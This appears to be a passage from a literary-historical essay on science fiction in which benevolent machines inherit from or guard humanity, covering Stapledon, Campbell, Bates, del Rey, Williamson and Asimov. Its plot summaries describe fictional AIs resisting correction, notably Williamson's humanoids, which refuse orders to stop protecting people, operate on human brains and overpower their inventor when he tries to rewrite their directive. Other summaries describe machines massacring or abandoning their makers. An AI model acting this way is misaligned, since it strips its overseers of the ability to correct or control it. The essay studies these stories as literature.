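# Benevolent Machine Heirs to Humanity in Science Fiction, 1940s–1970s

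## What a machine-heir story is, and what came before 1940

In a machine-heir story, humanity dies out, leaves or turns into something else, and a machine takes its place without having fought for it. Science fiction writers in the United States and Britain wrote a small number of these stories between the 1940s and the 1970s. The best known are the "City" stories by the American newspaperman Clifford Simak, in which robots and talking dogs inherit an Earth that people have abandoned. In "The Last Question" (1956), by Isaac Asimov, a biochemist famous for his robot stories, a computer outlives every human being and the stars. The British writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote several novels in which humans or other species replace their bodies with machines or give up bodies altogether.

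Humanity's heir, or successor, is whatever ends up in its place. A benevolent machine heir is a machine successor that neither destroyed humanity nor means it harm. This is a minimal standard, so the heir need not love people, remember them or notice that they have gone. Whether it carries anything human forward is a separate question.

### Revolt, service and inheritance

For most of the period, readers expected one of two other plots from a story about an intelligent machine. In the first, the machine rebels. The model is Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that introduced the word "robot". Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair put it into English in 1923. In the play, an island factory grows workers from artificial living matter. Its engineer has removed from the human design everything that does not help with work, including happiness and piano-playing. Governments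 buy robots as soldiers, people stop having children, and a company scientist secretly makes a few hundred robots more human to please the manager's wife. Those few lead the other robots in revolt. Their manifesto orders robots everywhere to kill all mankind, save the factories and go back to work. They spare one man, a builder, because he works with his hands.

The epilogue is odder than the plot that later writers borrowed. The manager's wife has burned the formula for making robots, so they too will die out. Then two of the humanized robots each offer to die in the other's place, and the builder sends them off together as a new Adam and Eve. The robots do become capable of love, but they inherited the world through a massacre, so the play is not a story of benevolent heirs, however well they behave afterwards.

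The literary scholar Roslynn Haynes, in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, treats *R.U.R.* as the prototype for a long run of stories and films in which inventors lose control of their creations. The plot had other sources too. *Computers in Fiction* (Franklin, 2000) lists living computers that seize the cities in a 1919 story and a metal brain that builds an army of 300-foot robots in one from 1926. Franklin judges that fiction about machines replacing people was commonplace by the 1930s. By 1946 the plot was familiar enough for Murray Leinster to joke about it. The narrator of Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" assures the reader that Joe, a home computer with ideas of its own, is not one of those ambitious robots who decide to wipe out the human race.

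Some of these replacements involve very little fighting. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), machines take over one human activity after another and learn to design their own offspring, until the human race is gone. Wright presented this as the next stage of evolution, and *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* quotes the one escape he allowed, a war disastrous enough to destroy the world's machinery. "Automata" is close to a machine-heir story but does not qualify, because the machines push humanity out and Wright meant it as a warning.

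In the second familiar plot, the machine stays a servant. Otto Binder, writing as Eando Binder, published "I, Robot" in 1939, about a robot named Adam Link who wants only to serve. When Adam's maker dies in an accident, armed men hunt the robot as a murderer. Adam fights back at first, then reads *Frankenstein*, understands why people fear him, gives up revenge and prepares to destroy himself. Asimov read the story and began his first robot story two months later. He scorned what he called the "Frankenstein complex", the assumption that a creation must turn on its creator. From 1942 his robots obeyed the Three Laws of Robotics, which required them not to harm humans, to obey them, and to protect themselves, in that order of priority.

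In a servant story, the robot may be kinder or cleverer than its owner, but the owner is still there at the end, and the question of what outlasts humanity does not come up. Servant stories still helped prepare readers for stories about machine heirs. In Asimov's "Evidence" (1946), an expert on robots admits that nobody can tell a robot from a very good human being. Haynes, in the Literary Hub essay, counts this against Asimov, whose robots are so human that they blur the issues other writers were exploring. The blurring is useful in a story of inheritance, because a reader who accepts that a machine can be as decent as the best people has less reason to see it as a disaster when only the machine remains.

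This report includes dogs and bodiless minds because the main writers did not keep them apart from machines. Simak's dogs have no hands, so robots handle things for them, and the animal and machine heirs appear together. (Raising an animal species to human-like intelligence or speech is called "uplift".) In "The Last Question", human minds eventually merge with the computer. Clarke imagined species that moved from flesh into machinery and later out of machinery too, a change called transcendence when humans undergo it. Sorting the stories by what the heir is made of would split several of them between categories. The stories also share the problem of how much of what people cared about can survive in something that is not a person.

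### How the magazines bought stories

Most of the American stories first appeared in pulp magazines, named for the cheap wood-pulp paper they were printed on. Pulps had painted covers and cost ten to twenty-five cents at newsstands, where they sold alongside western, detective and romance pulps. Hugo Gernsback launched *Amazing Stories*, the first English-language magazine wholly for science fiction, in 1926. *Astounding*, for many years titled in full *Astounding Science Fiction*, followed in 1930. John W. Campbell edited it from late 1937 until 1971 and renamed it *Analog* in 1960.

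Writers submitted finished typescripts, and an editor bought them, refused them or asked for changes. At most magazines the decision depended on one person's taste. Magazines paid by the word. *Astounding* paid about a cent a word in the late 1930s, and weaker magazines paid half that or less, some of them only after the issue had gone on sale. At a cent a word, a 6,000-word story earned sixty dollars, so anyone hoping to live on the work had to write quickly and with a particular editor in mind. A story that the best-paying editor refused could still be sold to a lower-paying magazine. The published stories therefore show what editors bought and are only indirect evidence of what writers wanted to write.

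American book publishers hardly touched magazine science fiction before the Second World War. Small presses run by enthusiasts began publishing it in the 1940s, and large publishers followed around 1950. Writers could then revise related stories, add linking passages and sell the result as a novel. A. E. van Vogt, who did this often, coined the term "fix-up" for such books, which include Simak's *City* (1952). A fix-up has both the original magazine dates of its stories and a later book date, and its linking text can change the meaning of a story that magazine readers had read years earlier without it.

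### Butler, Bernal and Stapledon

The most important forerunners, Samuel Butler, J. D. Bernal and Olaf Stapledon, came from outside this trade. They were British, wrote books for general readers, and thought about spans of time too long to fit easily into a short adventure story.

Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people have destroyed their machines. Part of it began as "Darwin among the Machines", an article he sent to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1863. He expanded this into "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuades the Erewhonians to destroy their machines. Its writer argues that machines are developing faster than any animal or plant ever has, and that their present lack of consciousness is little evidence about their future, since early life had none either. He adds that machines already reproduce through human beings, much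 as clover reproduces through the bee. He then considers the reassuring reply that the machines will need us, treat us as we treat useful animals, and leave us better off than we are. His only answer is horror at the thought that anything could supersede his race, and the Erewhonians side with him. The idea of a kindly machine successor was therefore in print by 1872, but it was presented as one that a sensible person would reject.

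Bernal, a crystallographer still in his twenties, did not reject it. *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (Bernal, 1929), a short work of prediction rather than a story, gave each person sixty to a hundred and twenty years of ordinary life for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons would then move the brain into a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood by machine, and wire it to new senses and limbs. These brains could be joined into a compound mind that would outlive its members, because each would pass on its memories and feelings to the whole before dying. Synthetic parts would replace brain cells one at a time, until the new life kept "none of the substance and all the spirit of the old", and it might eventually become radiation. Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He was less sure what the spirit consisted of. He expected feeling to come under conscious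 control, and thought the man of the future would probably have found that happiness is not an end of life. He did not expect everyone to be transformed. Those who were might have to reduce the numbers of the rest in self-defence, or might leave them the Earth as a human zoo, run so well that they would never suspect they were in one.

Stapledon's *Last and First Men* (1930) turned speculation of this kind into fiction. It follows eighteen human species, beginning with ours, across some two billion years. The Third Men build a super-brain that fills a concrete turret forty feet across. Its only instincts are curiosity and the urge to construct; it lacks tenderness, sex and any feeling for a group. It becomes autocrat and makes some ten thousand others like itself. When the Third Men rebel, the Great Brains kill nearly all of them, keeping a docile breed as slaves and a few specimens in cages.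 Then their research stalls. After thousands of years of experiments on the captives, the Brains conclude that their own worst defect is "the limitation of their insight into values", and that it comes from having too little body. They cannot correct this in themselves, so they design a better-balanced species to replace them and reach the knowledge they want on their behalf. These Fifth Men keep the old human aims, but subordinate them to new ones as far beyond us as ours are beyond an ape. A single chapter thus contains both a murderous successor and a voluntary handover. Clarke later recalled, in a remark that David Darling quotes, that the book had "an overwhelming impact upon me".

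*Last and First Men* ends with the last human species facing extinction on Neptune. In *Star Maker* (1937), Stapledon made humanity a minor episode in the history of the cosmos. An Englishman's mind leaves his body on a hillside and travels among the stars, joining with the minds of other explorers. Telepathic individuals link into the mind of a world, worlds link into the mind of a galaxy, and finally the whole cosmos becomes one mind that includes the narrator. The stars and nebulae are also alive, and SciFi Mind's *Olaf Stapledon's Star Maker* recounts that the nebulae communicate by gravitational stress, in messages that take millions of years to arrive. The cosmic mind briefly meets its creator, who regards it with an artist's detachment and goes on to make other universes. The book offered later writers a model of a mind without a body on the largest scale, but a bleak one, since Stapledon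 gave that mind no assurance that anything above it cared.

### Four questions about a successor

"The spirit of the old" is too vague a phrase for comparing one heir with another. Value continuity, the survival in a successor of what humans cared about, is easier to judge as four questions:

1. Does the successor remember humans?
2. Does it keep their moral rules?
3. Does it pursue ends that they set?
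4. Do love, art, curiosity and individuality survive in it?

Suppose the people of a river delta build machines to run their flood barriers, then have fewer and fewer children over several centuries until no people are left. Ten thousand years later, the descendants of those machines cover the continent. They still raise the barriers before each storm, and they can recite the name of every engineer who worked on the first one. Their builders taught them never to drown a living thing for convenience, and they still divert whole rivers around a family of otters. But every machine is a copy of every other, none of them prefers one companion to another, they make no music, and nothing outside the tide tables interests them.

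The first two answers are plainly yes and the fourth is no. The third depends on how one describes the end that people set. The machines are still pursuing it if people simply wanted barriers, but if the barriers were meant to keep somebody safe and dry, that purpose ended with the last inhabitant and the machines are only continuing a routine. Many people would call the outcome value loss, meaning that the things humans cared about have disappeared even though an intelligent successor thrives. They could say so without accusing the machines of any wrong, because these heirs are benevolent by the definition given earlier.

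In a different case, the archive burned long ago, and the machines have never heard of human beings, let the barriers rot and give no thought to otters. They also quarrel, fall in love, compose songs and build telescopes. Three answers are now no and one is yes, yet someone who cares more about there being love and music than about being remembered could reasonably prefer this second line of machines to the first. Adding up the answers would hide that disagreement, so each question needs its own verdict.

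The fourth question is the hardest to settle by observation, since a machine that sings may feel nothing. In fiction, a narrator can settle it by stating that the robot is lonely.

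## John W. Campbell as author and editor, 1932–1950

Between 1932 and 1935, Campbell published three stories in which the human race dwindles while its machines carry on, before he edited anyone else's stories on the subject. Critics often describe him as generally biased in favour of humanity, but these stories do not fit that description well.

### Three stories about a dwindling race

Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), which appeared in *Amazing Stories* when he was twenty-two, is narrated by a machine called F-2. By 2538 machines think for themselves, do all the work and live contentedly alongside their makers. The human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million in about four centuries, and most of the survivors pass the time with games and mock battles. A few still do science with the machines, which reason slowly and without error from facts to conclusions, while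 humans can jump to an answer without knowing how they reached it.

Invaders then arrive from another star with a beam that kills everything alive but leaves metal untouched. The machines, built to cooperate, find it hard to believe that anyone would destroy just to possess, and accept it only because a human scientist, Roal, tells them so. To try to save humanity, they pool the knowledge of their science machines in a new brain, F-1. F-1 takes up Roal's hunch about why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls into the proton, and uses it to build F-2, which runs on the annihilation of matter. F-2 finds a screen against the beam too late and has only enough power to shelter Roal and his colleague Trest, so everything else alive on Earth dies.

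Roal takes this calmly. He says that man was always a parasite, living first on plants and then on his machines, and that nature has removed him so that something better can develop. F-2 promises the two men that the machines will go on in humanity's name and complete its dreams, though Campbell never says what those dreams were. It then sets out to build a mind of pure force. Its first attempt declares that it has no need of matter and fires on F-2, and F-2 destroys it. The familiar plot of a creation rebelling against its maker thus lasts no more than a paragraph, and both sides are machines. The second attempt, a golden sphere, disables the invaders' flagship and orders the fleet home, because it sees no need to kill them. Campbell had therefore written a benevolent machine heir by 1932. F-2 fought for its makers and remembers them, and the sphere shows more restraint than the living creatures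 that wiped out humanity.

Campbell's "Twilight" (1934) has no invaders and much less plot. It was published only after F. Orlin Tremaine, then editor of *Astounding*, asked Campbell for work. Tremaine was also running Campbell's *The Mightiest Machine*, a more conventional story, and, according to the encyclopedia article *Twilight (Campbell short story)*, feared the pairing would confuse readers. "Twilight" therefore appeared under the name Don A. Stuart, which Campbell kept using for moodier stories like this one.

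A real-estate man driving through the American West in 1932 picks up a hitch-hiker, who turns out to be a scientist from the year 3059. An experiment threw him seven million years into the future, and he overshot his own time on the way home. He describes a city that people left at least 150,000 years earlier, where machines still tend the roof gardens, repair the streets and serve fresh food. He has to call a dozen other cities before a human being answers. The last people are small, gentle and large-headed, and may live for three thousand years, but a city of a hundred thousand has about one birth a month. They cannot understand the old recordings or the machines that feed them. One of them does advanced calculus in his head for the visitor, but only on request. The visitor concludes that they have lost their curiosity.

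No other species can take over from these humans. Their ancestors destroyed disease, then the insects, then the grazing animals, then life in the sea, as each extinction upset a balance and forced the next. Dogs lasted longer and became clever enough to drive machines in races, but they too died out after people stopped wanting their company. Ten years later, Simak began the stories in which dogs inherit the Earth. Before he leaves, Campbell's visitor finds thinking machines that somebody switched off ages ago. He starts five of them, connects them and orders them to build a machine that is curious, even if the work takes a million years.

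The heir in "Twilight" is thus a plan that one man makes on humanity's behalf, and he does not mention consulting the people still living there. It preserves a single human trait. The little people are still kind to each other and to strangers, and they still sing, but the visitor does not think this is enough to give them a future.

In October 1935 *Astounding Stories* printed the sequel, "Night", again under the Stuart name. A pilot tests an antigravity coil that instead acts on time, and he lands on an Earth so old that its air has frozen into snow. He finds a city whose machines could repair and copy themselves until the cold turned their coils into superconductors, removing the electrical resistance they depended on. Repair machines stand motionless halfway through their last jobs. The pilot uses up the city's remaining power calling Neptune, and a glowing metal globe arrives in a spaceship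 to collect him.

The globe is one of the thinking machines that still live on Neptune. It explains that humanity was almost gone when its kind appeared, that they did not then know how to save it, and that it was better anyway for man to end than to keep sinking. Dynamic Subspace's *John W. Campbell's "Night"* (2007) takes this to mean that the machines dropped humanity as dead weight. The globe's speech is more ambiguous, because its two reasons are hard to reconcile. The machines did no wrong if they could not have saved anyone, but if they could have tried and judged extinction to be best, they are much harder to call benevolent, even though they never attacked anybody. They do treat the pilot well, feeding him even though this noticeably depletes the last usable hydrogen in the solar system, and sending him home.

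The machines in "Night" are evidently the ones the visitor in "Twilight" ordered, since their designers made them curious for ever. They have investigated everything except one last problem, which they would prefer not to solve. The pilot suspects that they were glad to feed him because it brought their own end nearer. He thinks whoever designed them "gave them function and forgot purpose". "Night" works as an objection to the ending of "Twilight" because it suggests that, although curiosity may have made humans great, a machine with nothing else is as unable to stop as the other machines.

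In all three stories, humanity declines because machines remove every hardship. The globe in "Night" states as a law that species rise under pressure and decline without it. In "The Machine", which Campbell also published in 1935, a machine that has looked after humanity for generations reaches the same conclusion and leaves so that people will have to look after themselves.

### Campbell as an editor

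Campbell wrote little fiction after he took over *Astounding*, and put his ideas into other people's stories. Asimov was eighteen when he took the subway to the magazine's office on June 21, 1938, with the first story he had finished for publication. He recalled in *The Early Asimov* (1972), a collection of his stories with commentary, that Campbell talked to him for over an hour. Two days later Asimov received a two-page rejection that discussed the story seriously. Campbell told him much later that the story had been impossible, but that he would work with anyone who listened and kept trying.

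Campbell freely gave writers both plots and advice. SF Encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr* says it is impossible to assess how many classic stories grew from his suggestions, and notes that Asimov credited him with at least a half share in framing the Three Laws of Robotics. In a June 1942 letter, which Gorsch (2004) reprints in *Campbell on Heinlein*, Campbell told A. E. van Vogt that he was trying to "divert the stream of science-fiction a bit". He named van Vogt and Lester del Rey among the very few writers who could make the change felt, and mentioned a 25 per cent bonus he had paid van Vogt for a story he liked. He also sketched a future history that all the magazine's writers could share. So writers had many chances to learn Campbell's tastes before he rejected anything.

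### "Homo Sol" and the all-human galaxy

Campbell sometimes changed stories himself. In his commentary in the second paperback volume of *The Early Asimov* (1974), Asimov describes what happened to "Homo Sol", his nineteenth story, which he finished on January 1, 1940. Campbell had bought only one of the previous eighteen. He asked for two revisions of "Homo Sol", paid seventy-two dollars for it in April and ran it in September.

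In "Homo Sol", a federation of 288 worlds, all with more or less humanlike inhabitants, invites Earth to join because humans have just reached another star. Its psychologists expect a routine job but find a species that holds on to its weapons while its hosts are welcoming it, and that panics in crowds as no other species does. Humans also turn harmless museum pieces into armaments, making an automatic gun-aiming system out of an obsolete device for finding ore. The federation's commander thinks his side could probably beat the humans now, but expects that in two hundred years they would annex the galaxy. An irritable psychologist named Tan Porus solves the problem by sending envoys from two worlds whose people look like Zeus and Demeter, and the humans obey them.

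Asimov did not like Campbell's attitude to other intelligences, and he needed both revisions to bring the story close enough to what Campbell wanted. Even then, Campbell inserted several paragraphs in the final version without consulting him. Asimov does not identify these paragraphs. *The Homo Sol Trilogy of Isaac Asimov*, an essay on the story and its two successors, assumes that the insertions strengthened the theme of human superiority. That is likely, but Asimov does not say so. In the printed version, the cleverest character is still an alien, and his trick on the humans works.

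Asimov decided to avoid the problem in future by writing about a galaxy where every intelligent being was human, so that Campbell could not ask for the humans to come out ahead of anyone else. From 1942 he used this setting for the "Foundation" stories, which follow the collapse of a galactic empire and a plan to shorten the dark age after it. The critic Sam Moskowitz later praised the all-human galaxy as an innovation, and Asimov suspected that others put it down to a lack of imagination. He rejected both explanations and conceded that a galaxy with many intelligent species was far more probable. He had only wanted to avoid choosing between adopting views he found repugnant and losing a sale, which he also found repugnant.

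Asimov wrote this about thirty years after the event. His diary supplied the dates and payments, but he described it as a bare literary record that left out his feelings, so his account of his motive depends on memory. Campbell had died in 1971 and could not reply. But Asimov dedicated the book to Campbell and called him the person who had done most to start his career, so he had no obvious reason to invent an unflattering story about him.

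"The Imaginary", the sequel to "Homo Sol", is weaker evidence. It brought back Tan Porus but had no contest between humans and aliens, and Campbell rejected it in eight days. Asimov thought the missing contest probably had not helped. But Frederik Pohl, who was buying other work from Asimov at the time, also rejected it, so it may just have been a poor story.

### Humans and aliens

The supposed bias towards humanity covers at least three preferences: for humans over aliens, for humans over machines, and for hope over decline. An editor could hold any of them without the others, and each would affect a story about machine heirs differently.

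Campbell's preference for humans over aliens has the best documentary support. According to Asimov, Campbell liked to see humans defeat other intelligences, including more advanced ones, through daring, a sense of humour or a ruthless readiness to kill. In June 1940, in another of the letters that Gorsch reprints, Campbell told his friend Robert Swisher about a story he had just bought, in which a warrior race from Alpha Centauri conquers Earth. Two thoroughly crooked humans, a Philadelphia politician and a Chinese businessman, save the planet by corrupting the conquerors until they are too soft to fight. Campbell thought this "a rather lovely idea". *The Father of Science Fiction*, a retrospective essay on him, says that humans in his magazine were usually more inventive than aliens, even aliens with better technology.

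Evidence also points the other way. Campbell's most famous request to writers was for a creature that thinks as well as a man, or better than a man, but not like a man. He also printed stories told from such creatures' point of view. Van Vogt's "Black Destroyer" (1939) begins with the thoughts of a starving catlike predator as a human ship lands on its planet. The main characters of Hal Clement's "Proof" (1942) live inside the sun and find it hard to believe in solid matter. "Homo Sol" itself keeps to the aliens' point of view. In Murray Leinster's "First Contact" (1945), a human crew and an alien crew meet as equals. Neither dares to let the other follow it home, so they exchange ships.

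These stories are evidence against the view that Campbell wanted stupid aliens, or aliens seen only from outside. They are weaker evidence against Asimov's complaint, which was about who won. Van Vogt's predator is brilliant, but the humans still beat it. "First Contact" is the only one of these stories that ends in a draw between humans and aliens.

Asimov suspected that Campbell's feelings about aliens reflected his feelings about foreigners. To Asimov, Campbell seemed to assume that Americans were naturally superior to other people, and that a proper American had north-western European ancestry. He thought Campbell saw the "Nordic white", as Asimov put it, as representing humanity the explorer and conqueror. Asimov said that Campbell had never made him uncomfortable about being Jewish, and he would not call Campbell racist in any evil sense. Their disagreement over civil rights later strained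 their friendship badly, however.

Later writers have been less forgiving of Campbell. Alec Nevala-Lee, whose 2018 history of the magazine is quoted in *The Homo Sol Trilogy of Isaac Asimov*, wrote that at his worst Campbell expressed views that were "unforgivably racist". Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* treats it as settled that he was an open fascist. Gorsch points to two long letters Campbell sent to the writer Robert Heinlein in 1957, mostly explaining and defending slavery as beneficial in the long run. Samuel Delany recalled that in 1967 Campbell declined to serialize his novel *Nova*, saying readers would not identify with a black hero.

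Most of this dates from after 1950 and concerns real people, so it does not prove that racial feeling lay behind the alien stories of 1940. The novella "All" suggests a closer link. Campbell had written it but not published it, and in 1940 he gave the plot to Heinlein, who turned it into *Sixth Column* (1941). In Heinlein's version, a few Americans overthrow an occupying Asian army using a ray that can target people by race. Heinlein later said he had needed to remove racist elements from Campbell's original. The plot closely resembles the one Campbell enjoyed in his letter to Swisher, with Asians in place of the Centaurians, although one of Earth's rescuers in the Centaurian story is a Chinese businessman, which complicates the comparison.

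"Twilight" contains traces of the same outlook. The visitor is white and physically magnificent, the first of a new race that his father, a geneticist, produced by experiment. He ranks music by how civilized its makers are. He admires black American music, his example of the best music of the 1930s, but classes it as the work of "semisavages". A few pages later he insists that the dead city holds the hopes of the whole human race, including whites, blacks and Asians.

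### Machines and decline

Asimov's complaint did not concern machines, which Campbell was willing to place above humans in his own fiction. In "The Last Evolution", Roal calls the machines the children of men and thinks it better that they should inherit. In an afterword, the unnamed presenter of F-2's record agrees that machines are better than man. The story also satisfies the taste for victory over aliens, since the invaders lose to something humans built, which claims to act in humanity's name. An editor who saw machines as humanity's descendants could count a machine heir as a human victory. The flattering idea of human nature in "Homo Sol" also appears in this 1932 story. In both, humans have a reckless gift for jumping ahead that better-informed minds lack, and in "The Last Evolution" Roal passes the benefit of it to a machine before he dies.

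Campbell's share in the Three Laws is little evidence that he objected to machines superseding humans. The laws put a robot's own survival last, but they describe how a well-made machine behaves while there are people to protect and obey, and leave open what should happen once the people are gone. In the 1960s Campbell advised the young writer Vernor Vinge against a story about a superhuman mind, but because he thought nobody could write it.

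It is harder to say whether Campbell preferred hope to decline. In "Cosmic Corkscrew", the story Asimov brought to the office in 1938, the hero travels into the future and finds Earth empty of animal life, with no clue to the cause. Asimov's diary records that Campbell disliked the slow beginning and "the suicide at the end". He also disliked the first-person narration, the stiff dialogue and the length, since nine thousand words was awkward to fit into an issue. Asimov reports no objection to the empty Earth. Yet Campbell had included a suicide attempt in his own story "Night", where the pilot, sure that he will never get home, runs from the frozen roof down into the darkness of the dead city and shuts off his oxygen. He survives only because the field returns him to his own time.

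Campbell also published stories about catastrophe as an editor. In 1941 he showed Asimov a line by Ralph Waldo Emerson about how people would react if the stars appeared one night in a thousand years, and said he thought they would go mad. Asimov wrote "Nightfall" from that suggestion, and at the end of the story a whole civilization burns its cities for light. In 1947 Campbell ran Theodore Sturgeon's "Thunder and Roses", set in an America dying after an atomic attack, where the only victory left is not to strike back, so that life of some kind can continue.

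He may have minded resignation more than decline. His visitor in "Twilight" cannot save the little people, but he starts the machines before he leaves, and the characters in the "Foundation" stories accept the fall of the empire and work on what follows it. His refusal of Clarke's first novel about a stagnant city in the far future fits less neatly, because Clarke's hero spends the book trying to get out of the city. His dealings with Simak fit even less well. In 1944 Campbell began buying the "City" stories, in which most people leave the Earth to the dogs and the robots without trying to keep it.

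## Kind machines as guardians and heirs in Astounding, 1940–1952

Between 1940 and 1952 Campbell printed four stories by other writers in which well-meaning machines have taken charge of people or outlived them. In *The Complete Robot* (1982), Asimov divided the robot stories he had read as a young man into "Robot-as-Menace" and a much smaller class, "Robot-as-Pathos", which included the story of the hunted Adam Link. The four stories fit neither class, because their machines are more powerful than human beings and wish them well. The stories differ in who ends up giving the orders.

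### Robots that remake people

"Farewell to the Master", by Harry Bates, the first editor of *Astounding* (1930 to 1933), appeared in October 1940. In the story, a green ship materializes in Washington, and two days later a godlike man steps out, followed by an eight-foot metal robot. The man introduces himself as Klaatu and the robot as Gnut, and a madman in a tree immediately shoots him dead. Gnut stops moving. The Smithsonian Institution builds a museum wing around him, and scientists try to disable him permanently with electric currents, heat, acids and every known ray. Three months after the killing, a news photographer named Cliff Sutherland compares two of his pictures and sees that one of Gnut's feet has shifted.

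Cliff hides in the museum at night. He hears a mockingbird sing in December, watches Gnut struggle with a gorilla, and sees two copies of the man who recorded the museum's lecture. All of them soon die. Every body makes its own characteristic sound, and Gnut has learned to build a body from a recording of that sound. He has been practising so that he can recreate Klaatu, who left only a few recorded words. The new Klaatu can talk, but he too dies within minutes, because flaws in the recording carried over into his body. Cliff suggests that Gnut could use the original recording equipment to find and correct the flaws, and he gets the authorities to hand it over. Before they part, he asks Gnut to tell his master that the killing was an accident. Gnut replies that Cliff has misunderstood, and says, "I am the master."

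Bates hints at this shortly before, when the dying Klaatu mentions Earth's civilization and Gnut's, Cliff adds "And yours", and Klaatu gently repeats "And Gnut's". But Bates does not explain what Gnut's mastery consists of. Klaatu could be his ambassador, his friend or something like a cherished pet, and nobody says whether Klaatu's people once ruled the robots, so it is unclear whether Gnut is an heir. He is certainly kind, since he mourns the gorilla, spares Cliff, and takes no revenge on the species that shot Klaatu and then fired rays at Gnut himself. The film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), which BookBrainz describes as a loose adaptation of *Farewell to the Master*, drops the story's last line, but its Klaatu announces that his people have given robots irrevocable power over them in matters of aggression.

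The robots in Lester del Rey's "Instinct" are clearly humanity's heirs, and they are trying to bring the human race back. The copyright page of *The Best of Lester del Rey* dates the story to the January 1952 *Astounding*. *Men and Machines* (Silverberg, 1968), an anthology that reprints it, gives a 1951 copyright, probably because January issues went on sale in December. Long before the story opens, a war wrecked most of the robots and factories, and a biological weapon apparently killed the last people. The two remaining robots built one successor before they ran down, and twenty thousand years passed before robots began to have their own civilization. They now travel between the stars but do not dare to redesign themselves. They could add arms or replace speech with radio, but they suspect that humans died out after trying something similar.

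Senthree, a robot biologist, blames instinct. He thinks humans kept an urge to fight long after they needed it, and that robots can safely change because they have no instincts. To test this, he needs an intelligent animal that has them. After four hundred years and eleven failed couples, the authorities want to spend the money on colonies around Arcturus, and the public fears that a revived Man would take over again. Then an ancient robot surgeon, which Senthree found in a tar pit on Venus, points out errors in his human genes. With a day of funding left, a colleague nests four fields that each speed up time about ninefold. Together they speed it up about 6,561 times, which is enough for two embryos to grow up overnight.

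The man wakes in a bad temper and demands to know when they will eat. Robots run off to find food. Senthree has planned a tactful welcome, but when the man asks what Senthree wants, he bows and answers, "Nothing, Master. Only to serve you." Robots have an instinct after all, which nobody had detected because no human had been there to trigger it. The crowds Senthree had dismissed as superstitious had good reason to worry.

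Silverberg introduces the story by calling humanity a memory that these robots cherish. That description fits the nervous public less well than it fits Senthree, who spends his evening with his two human books: *Mein Kampf*, which baffles him, and a science fiction novel that he takes for history.

### Guarding people from harm

Unlike Gnut and Senthree, who don't set out to run anyone's life, the machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" run everything. *Astounding Science Fiction* printed the story in its July 1947 issue, under a line warning that it was good to serve and obey mankind, but to protect was to destroy.

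Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in a small town, finds that a competitor has opened nearby. Its humanoids are small, black, graceful and identical, and a single brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all. Their slogan, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", is also their Prime Directive, the rule on which their inventor based that brain. The inventor, an old man named Sledge, is lodging over Underhill's garage. His research in physics had led to a war that ruined Wing IV. He lost faith in people and tried to design machines that nobody could use for war or crime.

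The humanoids then apply his words in full. Those words set no limit on guarding people from harm, and almost everything people do carries some risk. Driving is dangerous, so a humanoid drives. They rule out most active sports for the same reason, and science too, since a laboratory can produce something dangerous. Humanoids also do every job better than people can, so they see no reason to let anyone take the risk of working. Underhill loses his business within days. His rebuilt house has no door knobs, and when he asks for some, a humanoid tells him that human beings no longer need to open doors.

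People with nothing useful to do become miserable, and the humanoids treat misery as another kind of harm. The directive forbids them to let people work or take chances, so they change the person instead, with drugs, hypnosis or brain surgery. Although the humanoids promise to obey, they refuse any order to stop protecting people, because following it would expose people to danger. Sledge had exempted himself, so that no humanoid may touch him or enter his rooms uninvited. The humanoids respect this exemption until he tries to rewrite the directive, and then they overpower him. He had built the brain to resist tampering so that no politician could turn it to war, and this precaution now prevents him from correcting his mistake.

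Sledge's last attempt, a weapon meant to set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV, fails. The humanoids operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, no longer believing that he invented them. Underhill has seen what happens to unhappy people, so he says he is happy and folds his hands.

No humanoid in the story has broken its rule or wants power for its own sake. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* contrasts the humanoids with robots that set out to destroy their creators, and finds a subtler threat in the humanoids' eagerness to help. In this story, value is lost while people are still alive and safe. They have no science and no purpose, and their art expresses only futility. Sledge thinks this is worse than war, crime and death.

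Williamson later recalled that Campbell, who was interested in telepathy experiments, suggested an idea for a sequel: people with nothing to do with their hands might develop powers of the mind. The result, "...And Searching Mind", ran in *Astounding* in 1948 and became the novel *The Humanoids* in 1949. In it, a small band of psychics fights the machines. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of a later edition containing both works, describes the novel as more hopeful than the story. That hope is doubtful, because the hero comes to approve of the humanoids only after his opponents have altered his mind.

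### From a human being to humanity

Asimov's First Law resembles Williamson's directive in that it forbids a robot both to injure a human being and to let one come to harm by doing nothing. But his robots weigh the Three Laws against one another as pressures of varying strength. In "Runaround" (1942), which first set the Laws out in full, a man on Mercury sends a robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The order is weak because he gives it casually, and the manufacturer has strengthened this expensive robot's instinct for self-protection. The robot therefore circles the pool at the distance where the order and the instinct balance. Another man breaks the deadlock by walking out into the deadly heat, so that the First Law overrides both. In Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s, a person often finds a similar conflict behind a robot's odd behaviour.

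"The Evitable Conflict", which *Astounding* printed in June 1950, is the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) and takes place in the 2050s. Four enormous computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, direct the world economy and have ended war and famine. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, brings the robot psychologist Susan Calvin a list of small failures. World Steel has made twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, a Spanish mercury mine is producing less, and a food plant at Tientsin has laid off workers. Waste in the Eastern Region has risen almost a hundredfold, from about a thousandth of one per cent of turnover to nearly a tenth of one per cent.

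Byerley has tried several explanations for the failures. The director of research at the company that builds the Machines insists that they cannot be faulty, but no human could check, because each was designed through ten rounds in which one artificial brain helped to design a more complicated one. Bad data is also unlikely, because a Machine would reject figures that clash with everything else on record, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees for Iowa. The remaining explanation is that people are disobeying the Machines. Byerley has found that men connected with the failures belong to the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful people who resent taking a machine's advice.

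Calvin answers that disobedience cannot cause errors, because the Machines allow for it. If a manager always makes a tenth more steel than the Machine recommends, the Machine learns this and recommends less, so the factory produces the right amount.

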